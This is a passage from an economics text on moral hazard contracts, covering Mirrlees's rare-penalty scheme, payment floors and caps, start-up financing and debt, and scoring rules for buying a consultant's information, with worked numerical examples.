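Let output be the agent's effort plus standard normal noise, and let his marginal cost of effort at the target be 1. The principal pays a flat sum, minus a penalty if output falls more than k standard deviations below its mean at the target. The marginal benefit of effort must equal 1, so the penalty must be 1/φ(k), where φ is the standard normal density.

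The last column of the table assumes that the agent's utility from a payment w is ln w, which has no lower bound.

| Cutoff below the mean | Chance of punishment at the target | Penalty in utility | Expected penalty | Expected pay above first-best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 7,470 | 0.24 | 27% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 165 million | 0.16 | 18% |

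The scheme works because very low outputs are strong evidence that the agent's effort was too low. An output exactly two standard deviations below the mean is about 4.5 times as likely when effort is one unit too low as when it is at the required level. The ratio rises to 33 at four standard deviations and 245 at six.

Stole gives a short proof that the loss vanishes. The contract penalizes only outputs below a cutoff, set k below the mean. At the cutoff, r(x), the proportional rate at which the probability of the output rises with effort, is −k. Each unit of expected penalty therefore adds at least k units to the marginal benefit of effort. Only one unit of marginal benefit is required, so the expected penalty is at most 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows.

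That bound also implies that the cost falls slowly. To bring the log-utility agent's expected pay within 1 per cent of the first-best cost, the principal would have to put the cutoff about 100 standard deviations below the mean and set a penalty with more than 2,000 digits.

These penalties deter small reductions in effort, but the principal must check separately that they deter large ones. If effort e costs the agent e²/2 and the target is e = 1, doing nothing saves him 0.5. With the cutoff at two standard deviations, doing nothing also raises his chance of punishment from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent and his expected penalty by 2.5, so he still chooses the target. But if each unit of effort costs 1 and the target is 20, doing nothing saves him 20. Punishment is then almost certain, but his expected penalty rises by only 18.1, so he prefers to do nothing. A cutoff at four standard deviations deters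 him because the penalty is much larger.

No contract in the sequence is the cheapest, since a more lenient cutoff with a harsher penalty is always cheaper. Holmström's condition for the cheapest contract also has no solution. It requires 1/u′(w(x)) to equal λ + ηr(x), but 1/u′(w(x)) is always positive, while λ + ηr(x) is negative for very low outputs because r(x) has no lower limit. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recounts that Mirrlees inferred from this contradiction that the principal must be able to approach the first best without reaching it, and then proved it.

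A cheapest contract can also fail to exist without such strong evidence. Moroni and Swinkels (2014), in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, construct examples that do not rely on unbounded likelihood ratios. If utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as ln w does at zero, no optimal contract exists for some effort costs.

### What a floor does

With a payment floor, the penalty can be no larger than the agent's utility from his flat pay minus his utility at the floor. If that difference is 18.5, the principal can use the contract in the first row of the table but neither of the others. To use the contract in the third row, she would have to make the flat pay worth 165 million units of utility more than the floor. She would then be threatening to take away an enormous salary, and the agent would keep nearly all of that salary as rent.

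A floor on pay stops the scheme only if the agent's utility at the floor is finite. An agent with log utility and no other wealth gets utility of minus infinity from a payment of zero, so a ban on negative payments would not protect him. If he has any savings or a legally guaranteed minimum income, his utility at the floor is finite and the scheme fails.

Such limits are common. Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, mention minimum wages, tax rules and the limited wealth of managers. A new chief executive may hope to earn hundreds of millions if the firm does well, but she would rarely have to pay that much if it did badly. Other settings rule out extreme punishments for different reasons. *Divide and Confer* (2025) studies how a decision-maker can gather information from others without paying them, and finds that punishments must then cover a range of events,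 which keeps the result strictly short of the first best.

With a floor, the cheapest contract has a simple form. Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels (2008), in *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, show that it pays the minimum over a range of outcomes and resembles a stock option. If w_min is the minimum payment, the contract satisfies

1/u′(w(x)) = max{1/u′(w_min), λ + ηr(x)}.

Pay is flat at low outputs and follows Holmström's condition above a threshold. The earlier version by Kadan and Swinkels compares this to the pay of authors who receive an advance and then royalties, and of salespeople who earn commission only above a quota.

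Output is again normal with variance 1, effort e lowers the agent's utility by e²/2, and the target is e = 1, so average output is 1. If the agent has u(w) = √w and the pay floor is zero, the agent's utility from pay is zero when output is below the threshold and rises linearly with output above it.

| Outside option | Threshold output | Utility per unit of output above the threshold | Expected pay | First-best cost | Risk premium | Cost of rent |
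|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.36 | 0.39 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 1.10 | 3.28 | 2.25 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent with no outside option gets a rent, and the principal pays him only when output is above average. Kadan and Swinkels prove this for any agent whose participation constraint is slack. Below the output at which r(x) changes sign, extra pay weakens incentives, and the principal doesn't need it to attract the agent.

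When the agent's outside option improves to 1, the principal starts paying him at a lower output but increases his pay less steeply as output rises. If output is more than about 1.6 above its mean, he gets less than he would have with the worse outside option.

The floor creates rent and also raises the risk premium. The principal cannot punish low output beyond the floor, so she must provide more of the incentive through high rewards, which make the agent's pay more variable. As the agent's outside option improves, the floor matters less and the premium falls towards 1. No contract can bring it below 1, because for this agent the premium is the variance of utility, and a smaller variance could not provide the required incentive.

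A higher floor on pay always raises the implementation cost once it rules out the contract the principal would otherwise use, but its effect on the agent depends on whether the participation constraint binds. Kadan and Swinkels show that if the constraint binds, the principal raises the threshold and makes pay rise faster above it, and the agent earns less over some middle range of outputs. If the constraint is slack, the agent earns more at every output.

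### When the agent would rather give up

The formula for the cheapest contract assumes that a contract that deters small changes in effort also deters large ones. A floor on pay can make this false, because an agent who earns nothing at low output has little to lose by giving up.

The contract in the second row of the table fails for a different agent, for whom effort e costs e²/6. The target is now e = 3, and the threshold moves up by 2 to match the higher average output. His marginal cost at the target is again 1. His total cost there is 1.5 and his outside option is 0, so the formula prescribes the same payments relative to average output. These payments leave him with nothing after his effort cost if he meets the target, but with about 0.02 if he does no work, because luck might still take output above the threshold. If his outside option were 0.5, the contract from the formula would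 pay him more at the target, and he would have no reason to choose zero effort.

*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* finds the same pattern in numerical experiments with 25 specifications. Apart from cases with fat-tailed noise, the first-order approach fails only when the agent's outside option is poor. In one example with log utility, output averages around $100,000 with a standard deviation of $50,000. The approach fails for an agent who would accept a job worth −$1,000 to him, but works at every positive outside wage shown.

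The paper also gives an algorithm for the cases in which the approach fails. It starts with the contract that deters small changes, then searches for the agent's best alternative. If he prefers that alternative to the target, the algorithm adds a constraint to deter it, recomputes the contract and searches again. Each added alternative e′ contributes a term to the right-hand side of Holmström's condition, a multiplier times

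1 − (probability of x under e′)/(probability of x under the target).

This is the same bracket as in the two-action problem. The contract then deters the tempting large deviation as well as small ones, so its payments no longer depend on r(x) alone.

A run takes about 3 to 14 milliseconds in the paper's benchmarks, but because effort is continuous, the search may never end. The fallback is to solve a convex programme on a grid of efforts and outputs, which takes about 230 to 240 milliseconds. This always finds the best contract for the grid, but its payments for very rare outputs are unstable because they have almost no effect on expected cost.

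### Huge rewards and payment caps

When a risk-neutral agent's pay cannot fall below a floor, the principal can use rare rewards instead of rare punishments. In the two-action problem, she pays only after the outcome that most strongly indicates the target, and the agent's rent is c/(L − 1), the same expression as the expected penalty above. L is now the probability of that outcome under the target divided by its probability under the free action. If c = 1 and a breakthrough has probability 0.1 per cent under the target and 0.001 per cent otherwise, a reward of about 1,010 leaves the agent a rent of about 0.01.

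*Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* finds that the best incentives shift from rewards towards punishments as the principal's monitoring shifts from detecting good news to detecting bad news. Agents in "star" roles work mainly for large rewards, while those in "guardian" roles work mainly to avoid severe punishment.

Rewards are more vulnerable to large deviations when effort is continuous. In the normal example with effort cost e²/2, a prize of 18.5 for output more than two standard deviations above its mean makes the marginal benefit of effort at the target equal to its marginal cost of 1. But at that effort the prize is worth 0.42 on average and the effort costs 0.5, so a risk-neutral agent would do better by exerting no effort.

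A cap on payments blocks rare, extreme rewards just as a floor blocks rare, extreme punishments. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how a cap affects the principal's profit when the agent is risk neutral, payments cannot be negative and the best outcome is worth 1 to the principal. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, the agent can do nothing at no cost, make a weak effort at a cost of 0.01, or make a full effort at a cost of 0.25. Any success is worth 1, but a few successes are outstanding.

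| Effort | Cost | Chance of success | Chance of outstanding success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 50% | 0.004% |
| Full | 0.25 | 100% | 0.1% |

Without a cap, the principal pays 250 after an outstanding success and nothing otherwise. Full effort then earns the agent 0.25 on average, which exactly covers its cost, and the principal keeps 0.75. Although an outstanding success is worth no more to her than an ordinary one, she rewards it because it is much stronger evidence of full effort.

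If she can't pay more than 10, this reward provides almost no incentive, so she must also pay about 0.46 for every ordinary success. An agent who made a weak effort would also receive much of that money. Inducing full effort now costs her about 0.47, and her profit falls to 0.53. As outstanding successes become rarer and the agent's cost of weak effort falls, the loss approaches 0.25. Chen and colleagues show that for any cap, however high, some examples have losses arbitrarily close to 0.25.

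The loss can also be arbitrarily large as a proportion of profit, but only on projects that were barely profitable to begin with. The paper uses an earlier result about contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the project's value. If the principal's best uncapped profit is V, a contract of this kind earns her at least

V / (4 log₂(4/V)).

Since the contract never pays more than 1, a cap of 1 cannot reduce the principal's profit below this level. The guarantee is weak, though. For V = 0.75 it is only about 0.08, far less than her profit in the example.

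Caps on pay affect other contracts too. Kadan and Swinkels point to firms that don't let salespeople earn more than their supervisors, and to Swedish labour law, which set pay bands for particular professions for much of the 1980s. When a cap raises the cost of inducing a given level of effort from a risk-averse agent, the cheapest contract pays exactly the cap over some range of outcomes.

### Errors, enforcement and gaming

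Mirrlees's scheme gets the agent to choose the target, so every punishment falls on an agent who did not shirk. The expected penalty accounts for these punishments only if the principal has the probabilities right. Suppose a clerical error records a disastrous output once in a million contracts, whatever the agent does. With the cutoff at four standard deviations, the error adds less than 0.01 to the expected penalty. At six, it adds 165, about a thousand times the expected penalty in the table. The error makes extreme outputs weak evidence of shirking, so beyond some point harsher penalties make the contract more expensive.

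Fat-tailed noise has a similar effect. If the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, cutoffs 2, 4 and 6 units below the mean lead to expected penalties of 1.03, 1.53 and 2.13. The expected penalty rises as the cutoff becomes more lenient because a very low output most likely reflects a large shock, and so is weak evidence about effort. With an exponential distribution whose mean is the agent's effort, the expected penalty at a target of 1 is at least 1, because r(x) never falls below −1.

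A principal who assumed a normal distribution would probably not notice such a mistake, because the scheme depends on events so rare that she has almost no data on them.

Enforcement is just as doubtful. With log utility, a utility penalty of 18.5 leaves the agent with less than a hundred-millionth of his normal pay. The penalty of 7,470 leaves him with a fraction that has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point, and a gift of one cent would undo it. Courts and creditors cannot enforce such small differences in pay, and an agent who faces ruin may leave. The principal may also be tempted to renegotiate once the agent has acted. If he expects her to relent on any penalty above a certain size, the effect is the same as a payment floor.

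Holmström regards the normal distribution as a natural choice, but he calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic because the agent controls only the mean of output, while the principal can tailor the payment for every possible output. A salesperson has more control than that, since she can watch her results during the month and shift sales between months to meet a target.

Mirrlees's scheme punishes only very low output, so an agent can game it with little work. Suppose the cutoff is four standard deviations below mean output when the agent works, and making no effort lowers the mean by one standard deviation. If he makes no effort, his output falls below the cutoff about once in 740 times. If he can raise those few results above the cutoff, perhaps by counting some of next month's sales early, he avoids both the work and the punishment.

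In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model, the agent can adjust his effort throughout the period as results come in. If he keeps his effort constant, final output is normally distributed, as in Mirrlees's example, but the best contract now pays him a fixed amount plus a fixed share of output, and the risk premium no longer vanishes. If the agent has constant absolute risk aversion ρ, the variance is 1 and his marginal cost of effort is 1 in money, he must receive all of each extra unit of output and the risk premium is ρ/2.

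Rare punishments are even less useful to the principal when the agent is fully flexible. If pay were flat above a cutoff and higher output cost him more, he would produce exactly the cutoff. To implement a target that spreads output over many levels, the principal must compensate him for the marginal cost of each one, which fixes the differences in his utility between them. She can still threaten any punishment for outcomes that the target never produces, but this does not reduce the risk he bears across the outcomes it does produce. *Buying Opinions* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a risk-averse agent who gathers and reports information. Even without limited liability, the principal must expose him to risk to make him do the work and report honestly, and that risk destroys surplus.

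## When payments cannot exceed what the project earns

The founder of a start-up often has no money of his own, and his investors can lose only what they put in. Both sides' payments must then come out of the project's return. So the founder's pay not only has a minimum of zero but also cannot exceed that return, and this upper limit is lowest when the project does badly.

In Krähmer's model, an entrepreneur with no wealth needs capital K from an investor, and both are risk neutral. From here on, K denotes this capital, not the implementation cost. If the project returns x, the investor gets S(x) and the entrepreneur keeps w(x) = x − S(x). Neither amount may be negative, so S(x) must lie between 0 and x. The rule S is a security, such as debt or equity. Once the entrepreneur has the money, he privately chooses a distribution over returns, at a cost that is convex, smooth and monotone as before.

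The entrepreneur is the agent, but here he also proposes the contract. He receives any rent himself, so it is no loss to him. But the investor will not put in K unless she expects at least K back, and whatever the entrepreneur must keep to maintain his incentives cannot go to her.

### Some targets become impossible

Under flexible choice, incentives determine the entrepreneur's share up to a constant m. For every return x that the target produces, w(x) = c_μ(x) + m, where c_μ(x) is the marginal cost of that return. If pay has only a floor, the principal can always satisfy it by choosing a high enough m, which is why Georgiadis and colleagues found every distribution implementable. Capping pay at what the project earns also puts an upper limit on m.

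The floor requires m ≥ 0, because marginal cost is zero at the lowest return. The ceiling requires c_μ(x) + m ≤ x for every return that the target produces. Krähmer shows that some contract gives the entrepreneur the right incentives within the two limits exactly when

0 ≤ m ≤ the lowest value of x − c_μ(x) among the returns that the target produces.

This interval is empty if the marginal cost of some return is greater than the return. In the earlier example with three outputs, the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) had marginal costs of 0, 1.8 and 5.4. If the outputs sell for 1, 3 and 7, then x − c_μ(x) is 1, 1.2 and 1.6, so m can be anything from 0 to 1. If high output sells for only 5, no contract implements the target, because the entrepreneur would need to receive at least 5.4 for it.

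*When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2026) describes a similar limit for a manager who chooses only his effort. The strongest incentive a contract can give him is the whole output. If he would not choose a given level of effort even then, no contract can induce it.

The investor's need to recover her capital narrows the interval further. With prices of 1, 3 and 7, the expected return is 2.8 and the expected marginal cost is 1.62, so she can expect at most 1.18, when m = 0. Each unit added to m lowers that amount by one unit.

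### A test for the first best

The first-best distribution μ* maximises the expected return minus the entrepreneur's cost. At this distribution, x − c_μ*(x) must be the same for every return it produces, and no higher for any other return, or moving a little probability would raise the surplus. The common value is at least as high as the lowest possible return, so it is not negative and the interval for m is never empty. It remains only to check whether the investor gets her money back. Krähmer's test is

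Σ μ*(x) x − M(μ*) ≥ K,

where M(μ*) is again the expected marginal cost, the least that the entrepreneur can expect to keep. If the first best passes, he can promise the investor exactly K on average. He then keeps all the remaining surplus, as he would if she could observe his choice.

Many projects fail this test. Since x − c_μ*(x) is constant, the investor receives the same payment after every return that the first best produces, so that payment cannot exceed the smallest of those returns. If the smallest return is less than K, she cannot recover her capital.

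The first best is more likely to be achievable if it never produces a very bad outcome. In that case, the convexity of costs determines how much the investor can get. Suppose success is worth 12 and failure is worth nothing. For each of these three entrepreneurs, the first best is certain success, which costs them 5.

| Entrepreneur's cost | Marginal cost at p = 1 | Most the investor can get |
|---|---|---|
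| 5p | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5p + 2.5p² | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 5p² | 10 | 2 |

The entrepreneur has to keep an amount equal to his marginal cost, which equals his total cost of 5 if costs are linear and exceeds it otherwise. With linear costs, he can therefore finance the first best whenever it is worth doing. More convex costs leave less for the investor. If the project needs 3, the third entrepreneur cannot finance certain success, even though it would create a surplus of 4 after subtracting the investor's capital.

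### Funding the running example

In the running example, where the entrepreneur's cost is 5p² and success is worth 6, his marginal cost at the first best, p = 0.6, is also 6. He chooses this p only if he keeps the whole return. That leaves nothing for the investor, so no investor will fund the first best, however little capital it needs.

For a lower p, he keeps 10p after success and the investor gets 6 − 10p. Her expected payment is

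p(6 − 10p) = 6p − 10p².

If K = 0.8, her expected repayment covers her capital at every target from p = 0.2 to p = 0.4. After success, she takes 4 of the 6 at p = 0.2 and only 2 at p = 0.4, but success is twice as likely at p = 0.4. The entrepreneur prefers p = 0.4, where the surplus after his cost and her capital is 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 at the first best.

| Capital needed | Best target an investor will fund | Investor's payment after success | Net surplus | First-best net surplus |
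|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | none | – | 0 | 0.6 |

The investor can expect to receive at most 0.9, the same limit the lender faced earlier when the agent borrowed to buy the project. Promising the investor more than 3 after success doesn't raise this limit, because the entrepreneur then works so much less that the investor's expected payment falls. Projects that need an investment between 0.9 and 1.8 therefore go unfunded, even though they would create a surplus.

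Economists call this credit rationing, and the entrepreneur's own money can relieve it. In *Module 7*, a set of lecture notes on debt, Georgiadis works out how much the entrepreneur needs when he either works or shirks. Let working cost him B and raise the probability of success by Δ, to p_H. He works only if he keeps at least B/Δ after success, so a lender can expect at most p_H(R − B/Δ) from a project that returns R if it succeeds. The entrepreneur must supply the rest of the capital. In the running example, an entrepreneur with 0.4 of his own could borrow 0.8 to start the project that needs 1.2, and he would choose p = 0.4.

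### Worse returns, but not necessarily riskier ones

When many returns are possible, the entrepreneur also chooses how risky the project is. Krähmer sorts cost functions by how the cost changes when a distribution becomes more spread out but keeps the same mean.

The cost falls with risk if a breakthrough is easier to achieve than a reliable return, as may be true of the young firms that venture capitalists finance. The least costly way to reach a given mean return is then to gamble on the lowest and highest possible returns. For example, let the return x be anything from 0 to 6 and let the cost be 5a², where a is the average of √(x/6). A sure return of 3 costs 2.5, but an even chance of 0 or 6 costs only 1.25. An entrepreneur with these costs uses only the two extremes, as in the running example. If he cannot achieve the first best, the best he can do (the second best) has a lower probability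 of the high return than the first best.

In mature industries, where large innovations are hard, the cost may rise with risk. The entrepreneur then aims for a sure return, which is lower in the second best than in the first best. Suppose the cost is (a/16)², where a is now the average of x². The first best is a certain return of 4, which costs 1. The entrepreneur has to keep 2 of that return, which leaves 2 for the investor, so he can finance the first best if he needs no more than 2. If he needs 2.3, he has to choose a lower return of about 3.57. No investor will put in more than about 2.38.

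These comparisons require the entrepreneur's minimum share to respond to risk in the same direction as his cost. Krähmer shows that it does if the cost depends on a few averages like a, and if raising one average never lowers the marginal cost of another. If the cost depends on only one average, Krähmer can rank the two solutions whether the cost rises with risk, falls with it or does neither consistently. If it depends on several averages and does not respond consistently to risk, he does not determine the ranking.

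Where he can rank them, the first best is at least as likely as the second best to exceed any given return (first-order stochastic dominance). He therefore rejects the general conclusion that limited liability makes entrepreneurs take too much risk. When riskier returns take less effort to produce, some risk is also good for society, though not if failures hurt outsiders. Hellwig (2009) did find too much failure risk, in a model where the entrepreneur chooses that risk directly. In the running example, the fall in p from 0.6 to 0.4 also raises the chance of failure, from 40 to 60 per cent, but the variance of the return stays at 8.64.

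### Why investors might hold debt

With two outcomes, the form of the security hardly matters. The investor's payment of 2 after success could be the repayment of a debt or a one-third share of the return. With more outcomes, debt and a share of the return are different contracts, and Innes (1990) gave a well-known argument for debt. In his model, both sides are risk neutral and protected by limited liability, the entrepreneur chooses only his effort, and the likelihood ratio rises with output.

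The earlier two-action example fits these assumptions. Working costs the entrepreneur 1.2 and changes the probabilities of low, middle and high output from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Here the outputs are worth 1, 3 and 6, respectively. Each security in the table gives the investor as much as possible while the entrepreneur still works.

| Security | Investor's payment after low / middle / high | Investor's expected payment |
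|---|---|---|
| Reward for high output only | 1 / 3 / 2 | 2.3 |
| Debt of 2.25 | 1 / 2.25 / 2.25 | 2.125 |
| Equity, about 29% | 0.29 / 0.88 / 1.76 | 1.26 |

Rewarding only high output is again cheapest, so the investor collects the most by taking everything after low and middle output. Georgiadis derives this all-or-nothing pattern for a continuum of outputs, where the investor takes the whole output below a threshold and nothing above it.

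Such a contract gives both parties a reason to cheat. If output is 3, the entrepreneur can secretly borrow another 3 and report an output of 6. He then receives 4, repays the loan and keeps 1 instead of nothing. If output is 6, the investor would gain by sabotaging the project so that it yields only 3. Innes therefore required that the investor's payment never fall as output rises, which makes the security monotone.

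Debt is optimal under this requirement. When returns are below the face value, debt gives the investor everything, so no other security can pay her more. Above the face value, her payment under debt stays flat, while under another monotone security it can keep rising. If that security has the same expected payment as debt, more of the payment comes from high returns, which effort makes more likely. The investor then gets more of the gain from effort, so the entrepreneur has less reason to work.

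Poblete Lavanchy and Spulber (2012), in *The form of incentive contracts*, give a more general condition based on a critical ratio, which measures the return to giving the agent incentives in each state of the world. The optimal contract is debt if this ratio rises with the state and a capped bonus if it falls.

If the investor also sees a signal of effort, such as a credit rating, the best contract is still debt, but its face value may depend on the signal. When output is below the face value, the manager already gets nothing, so bad news cannot lower his pay. When output is above it, he already keeps every additional unit, so good news cannot make his pay rise any faster. Chaigneau and colleagues show that the signal affects the face value only if it provides further information about effort once the parties know that output has reached the face value. Holmstrom's informativeness principle,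 which holds that any informative signal is valuable, therefore fails here.

Innes's result depends on the entrepreneur being risk neutral. Debt leaves him with nothing after a bad outcome, so it shares risk poorly if he is risk averse. *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics* (Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews, 2003) finds that debt can still be the best initial contract if the investor observes the entrepreneur's effort and the two can renegotiate before the return arrives. As in Hermalin and Katz's model, they then replace the risky contract with one that shares risk better. But if the investor has all the bargaining power, debt may make the entrepreneur work too hard, because he works partly to avoid a risk that renegotiation would remove.

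### Debt when the entrepreneur can also choose risk

Innes's entrepreneur cannot choose how risky the project is. Hebert (2018), in *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, allows for both low effort and excessive risk. Debt is still optimal in his benchmark model, even though it might tempt the entrepreneur to gamble. Hebert finds that the variance of the investor's payment summarises the welfare loss from both problems.

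A case with quadratic costs shows where the variance comes from. Let q(x) be the probability of return x if the entrepreneur does nothing, and let any other distribution μ cost him

(θ/2) Σ [μ(x) − q(x)]² / q(x),

where a larger θ makes changes more costly. As long as every probability stays positive, he changes the probability of each return in proportion to how far his share there differs from his average share. In the first best he would respond to the whole return in the same way. The investor's payment is the part he ignores, and the surplus lost is

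variance of S(x) / (2θ),

with the variance calculated under q. A constant repayment would cause no loss, but the investor cannot receive more than the project earns.

Under debt with face value D, the investor receives D if the return covers it and the whole return otherwise. Her payment is therefore as close to the constant D as the limit allows at every return, so no other permitted security with the same expected value has a lower variance. Suppose returns of 1, 3 and 6 are equally likely under the default distribution, and the investor's payment must average 2 under that distribution.

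| Security | Investor's payment after 1 / 3 / 6 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of 2.5 | 1 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.50 |
| All-or-nothing pattern | 1 / 3 / 2 | 0.67 |
| Equity, 60% | 0.6 / 1.8 / 3.6 | 1.52 |

However, the investor needs an average of K under the distribution the entrepreneur actually chooses, and that distribution depends on the security. With quadratic costs, the best security therefore also gives the investor a share of any return above the face value. More generally, Hebert finds that in some models outside his benchmark, mixtures of debt and equity are exactly optimal and pure debt is approximately optimal.

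Hebert's results depend on the form of the cost function. He uses divergences, a family that includes relative entropy, so his costs are not monotone. Krähmer adds that Hebert's argument for debt also requires monotone securities, except when the divergence is relative entropy.

In Krähmer's model, even when debt is optimal, many other securities are too. Incentives determine the investor's payment only for returns that the chosen distribution produces, and his solutions have few such returns. For any other return, the security only has to leave the entrepreneur too little to make him choose a distribution that produces it. By contrast, Chaigneau and colleagues read the work of Georgiadis and colleagues as showing that debt is generally not optimal under flexible choice.

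The running example shows this if returns between 0 and 6 are possible and the cost is 5a², with a the average of √(x/6). At p = 0.4, the marginal cost of a return x is 4√(x/6). Debt of 2 leaves the entrepreneur x − 2 when x is above 2 and nothing otherwise, while a one-third equity stake for the investor leaves him 2x/3. Neither payoff exceeds the marginal cost at any return, and both equal it at 0 and 6, so both contracts implement the target. Both pay the investor 0.8 on average. Both are also monotone, so Innes's requirement rules out neither.

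Relative entropy avoids this problem, because the marginal cost of making a return more likely falls without limit as its probability approaches zero. The entrepreneur then gives every return some probability, and incentives determine the investor's payment at each one, up to the constant. Krähmer suggests adding noise to his model, so that a fully flexible entrepreneur could no longer avoid the returns in between.

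## Paying for information

Investors who buy stock picks and firms that hire consultants are paying for knowledge, not output. The knowledge may come with proof, but often the principal gets only an opinion. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang quote an FC Barcelona scout on a player's positioning: "He is always where he should be." No court could check how closely the scout watched the player or what he really thought. But the club will eventually see how good the player is, and it can pay the scout more if he was right.

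The agent now chooses how to investigate, which the principal can't observe, and the target is a distribution over his beliefs afterwards. Suppose a consultant must judge whether a product will succeed. Let x be the probability he assigns to success. He and the principal both start with a prior of 1/2, and she wants him to learn enough to end up at either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal probability.

The consultant can investigate in any way he likes, so he can choose any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. (If he expected the evidence to make him more optimistic on average, he should be more optimistic already.) The further his beliefs spread out from the prior, the more he learns.

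Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that each belief x has a cost κc(x), where c is convex and equals zero at the prior, and that the cost of a distribution is the average cost of its beliefs. A higher κ makes all information more expensive. In the running example, κ = 1 and c(x) = (x − 1/2)², so the target costs the consultant (1/4)² = 0.0625.

After investigating, the consultant reports one of the target beliefs. His pay depends on this report and on whether the product succeeds, which both sides later learn. The contract must therefore get him both to investigate as the principal wants and to report honestly.

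### The supporting line

Suppose the consultant gets 0.5 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. A report of 3/4 is correct if the product succeeds, and a report of 1/4 is correct if it fails. If he ends up believing 3/4 and reports it, his expected pay is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, or 0.3125 after subtracting the cost of that belief. A belief of 1/4 leaves him the same amount. If he doesn't investigate, he can only guess, and his expected pay is 0.25.

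We can plot his net payoff from the best report against his belief. If he splits the prior into two beliefs, his average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the curve at those beliefs. He wants this height to be as large as possible, so the best line lies on top of the curve and touches it only at the beliefs he will choose. Here the line is flat at a height of 0.3125 and touches the curve at 1/4 and 3/4.

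The principal can construct the payments by picking any straight line h(x) and drawing the tangent to h(x) + κc(x) at each target belief. The tangent at a belief sets the payments for reporting that belief. Its height at x = 1 is the payment if the product succeeds, and its height at x = 0 is the payment if it fails. Because h(x) + κc(x) is convex, the tangents never rise above it, so no report can leave the agent with more than h(x), whatever he believes. An honest report of a target belief leaves him with exactly h(x).

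In the example, the principal takes h(x) = 0.3125. At a belief of 3/4, the tangent has a height of 0.375 and a slope of 0.5, so it equals 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, which are the payments above.

The principal can therefore implement every target whose beliefs all lie strictly between 0 and 1, but it cannot implement one that includes a belief of 0 or 1 if the marginal cost of learning has no upper limit. Some common cost functions, including those based on entropy, have this property. With quadratic costs, the marginal cost stays finite, so the principal can implement these targets too.

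The line touches the curve only at 1/4 and 3/4, and only an even chance of the two averages to 1/2, so the target is the consultant's one best choice. The principal therefore does not have to rely on the consultant's goodwill, unlike in the earlier example with three outputs. With n possible states of the world, she never needs a target with more than n beliefs, because any larger target is a lottery over simpler ones, and she can run that lottery herself at no greater cost by drawing a contract at random.

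The tangents also give a familiar formula. With h(x) = 0, a report of x earns

0.25 − (1 − x)² if the product succeeds, and 0.25 − x² if it fails.

Apart from the constant, this is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating his true belief. If the principal accepted every report, the consultant would break even however much he investigated. She makes him strictly prefer the target by accepting only reports of 1/4 and 3/4. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) instead treats ordinary contracts as scoring rules and uses the shape of the agent's cost curve to find the cheapest contract under a payment floor.

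### Fixed differences and free levels

Every contract that implements the target has the same differences in pay between reports within each state. The contract must pay 0.5 more for a report of 3/4 than for a report of 1/4 if the product succeeds, and 0.5 less if it fails.

The reason is the same as for physical output, but it applies within each state. If the consultant becomes slightly more likely to report 3/4 when the product will succeed, he must become less likely to report 1/4 in that state by the same amount. The pay difference between the two reports must therefore equal the marginal cost of that change.

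The principal can freely choose the level of pay in each state. For example, she can add a bonus whenever the product succeeds, whatever the report was. Xia points out that this bonus provides no incentive because the agent's investigation does not affect which state occurs. A principal who buys information can therefore choose one number freely for each state, whereas one who pays a flexible agent for physical output can choose only one in total. In the picture, she can tilt the line as well as raise or lower it.

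### Deep pockets and a payment floor

If the consultant is risk neutral and has enough money to pay any penalty, the principal can lower every payment until the consultant is just willing to sign. With an outside option of zero, he receives 0.1875 for a correct report and pays 0.3125 for a wrong one. He is right three times out of four, so his expected pay is 0.0625, which equals his cost of learning. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that every target with beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 can be implemented cheaply in this case.

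If pay cannot be negative, she can pay no less than zero for a wrong report, so she must pay 0.5 for a correct one. His expected pay is then 0.375. If his outside option is zero, he keeps a rent of 0.3125. The target can be implemented cheaply once his outside option reaches 0.3125.

He could get most of this rent without doing any work, because he would earn 0.25 from a pure guess. The option to guess makes small amounts of learning especially expensive for the principal relative to what they cost the agent.

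| Target beliefs | Pay for a correct report | Learning cost | Expected pay with a floor at zero | Outside option needed for cheap implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

When the outside option is zero, the principal pays 12 times the learning cost for the least informative target and 4.5 times for the most informative.

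For any two-state problem, let q be the prior, and let x_L and x_H be the target beliefs below and above it. When wrong reports earn nothing, the supporting line has a height of κa₀ at x = 0 and κa₁ at x = 1, where

a₀ = x_H c′(x_H) − c(x_H) and a₁ = −(1 − x_L) c′(x_L) − c(x_L).

Its height at the prior is the agent's net payoff. The target is therefore cheap exactly when his outside option is at least that high:

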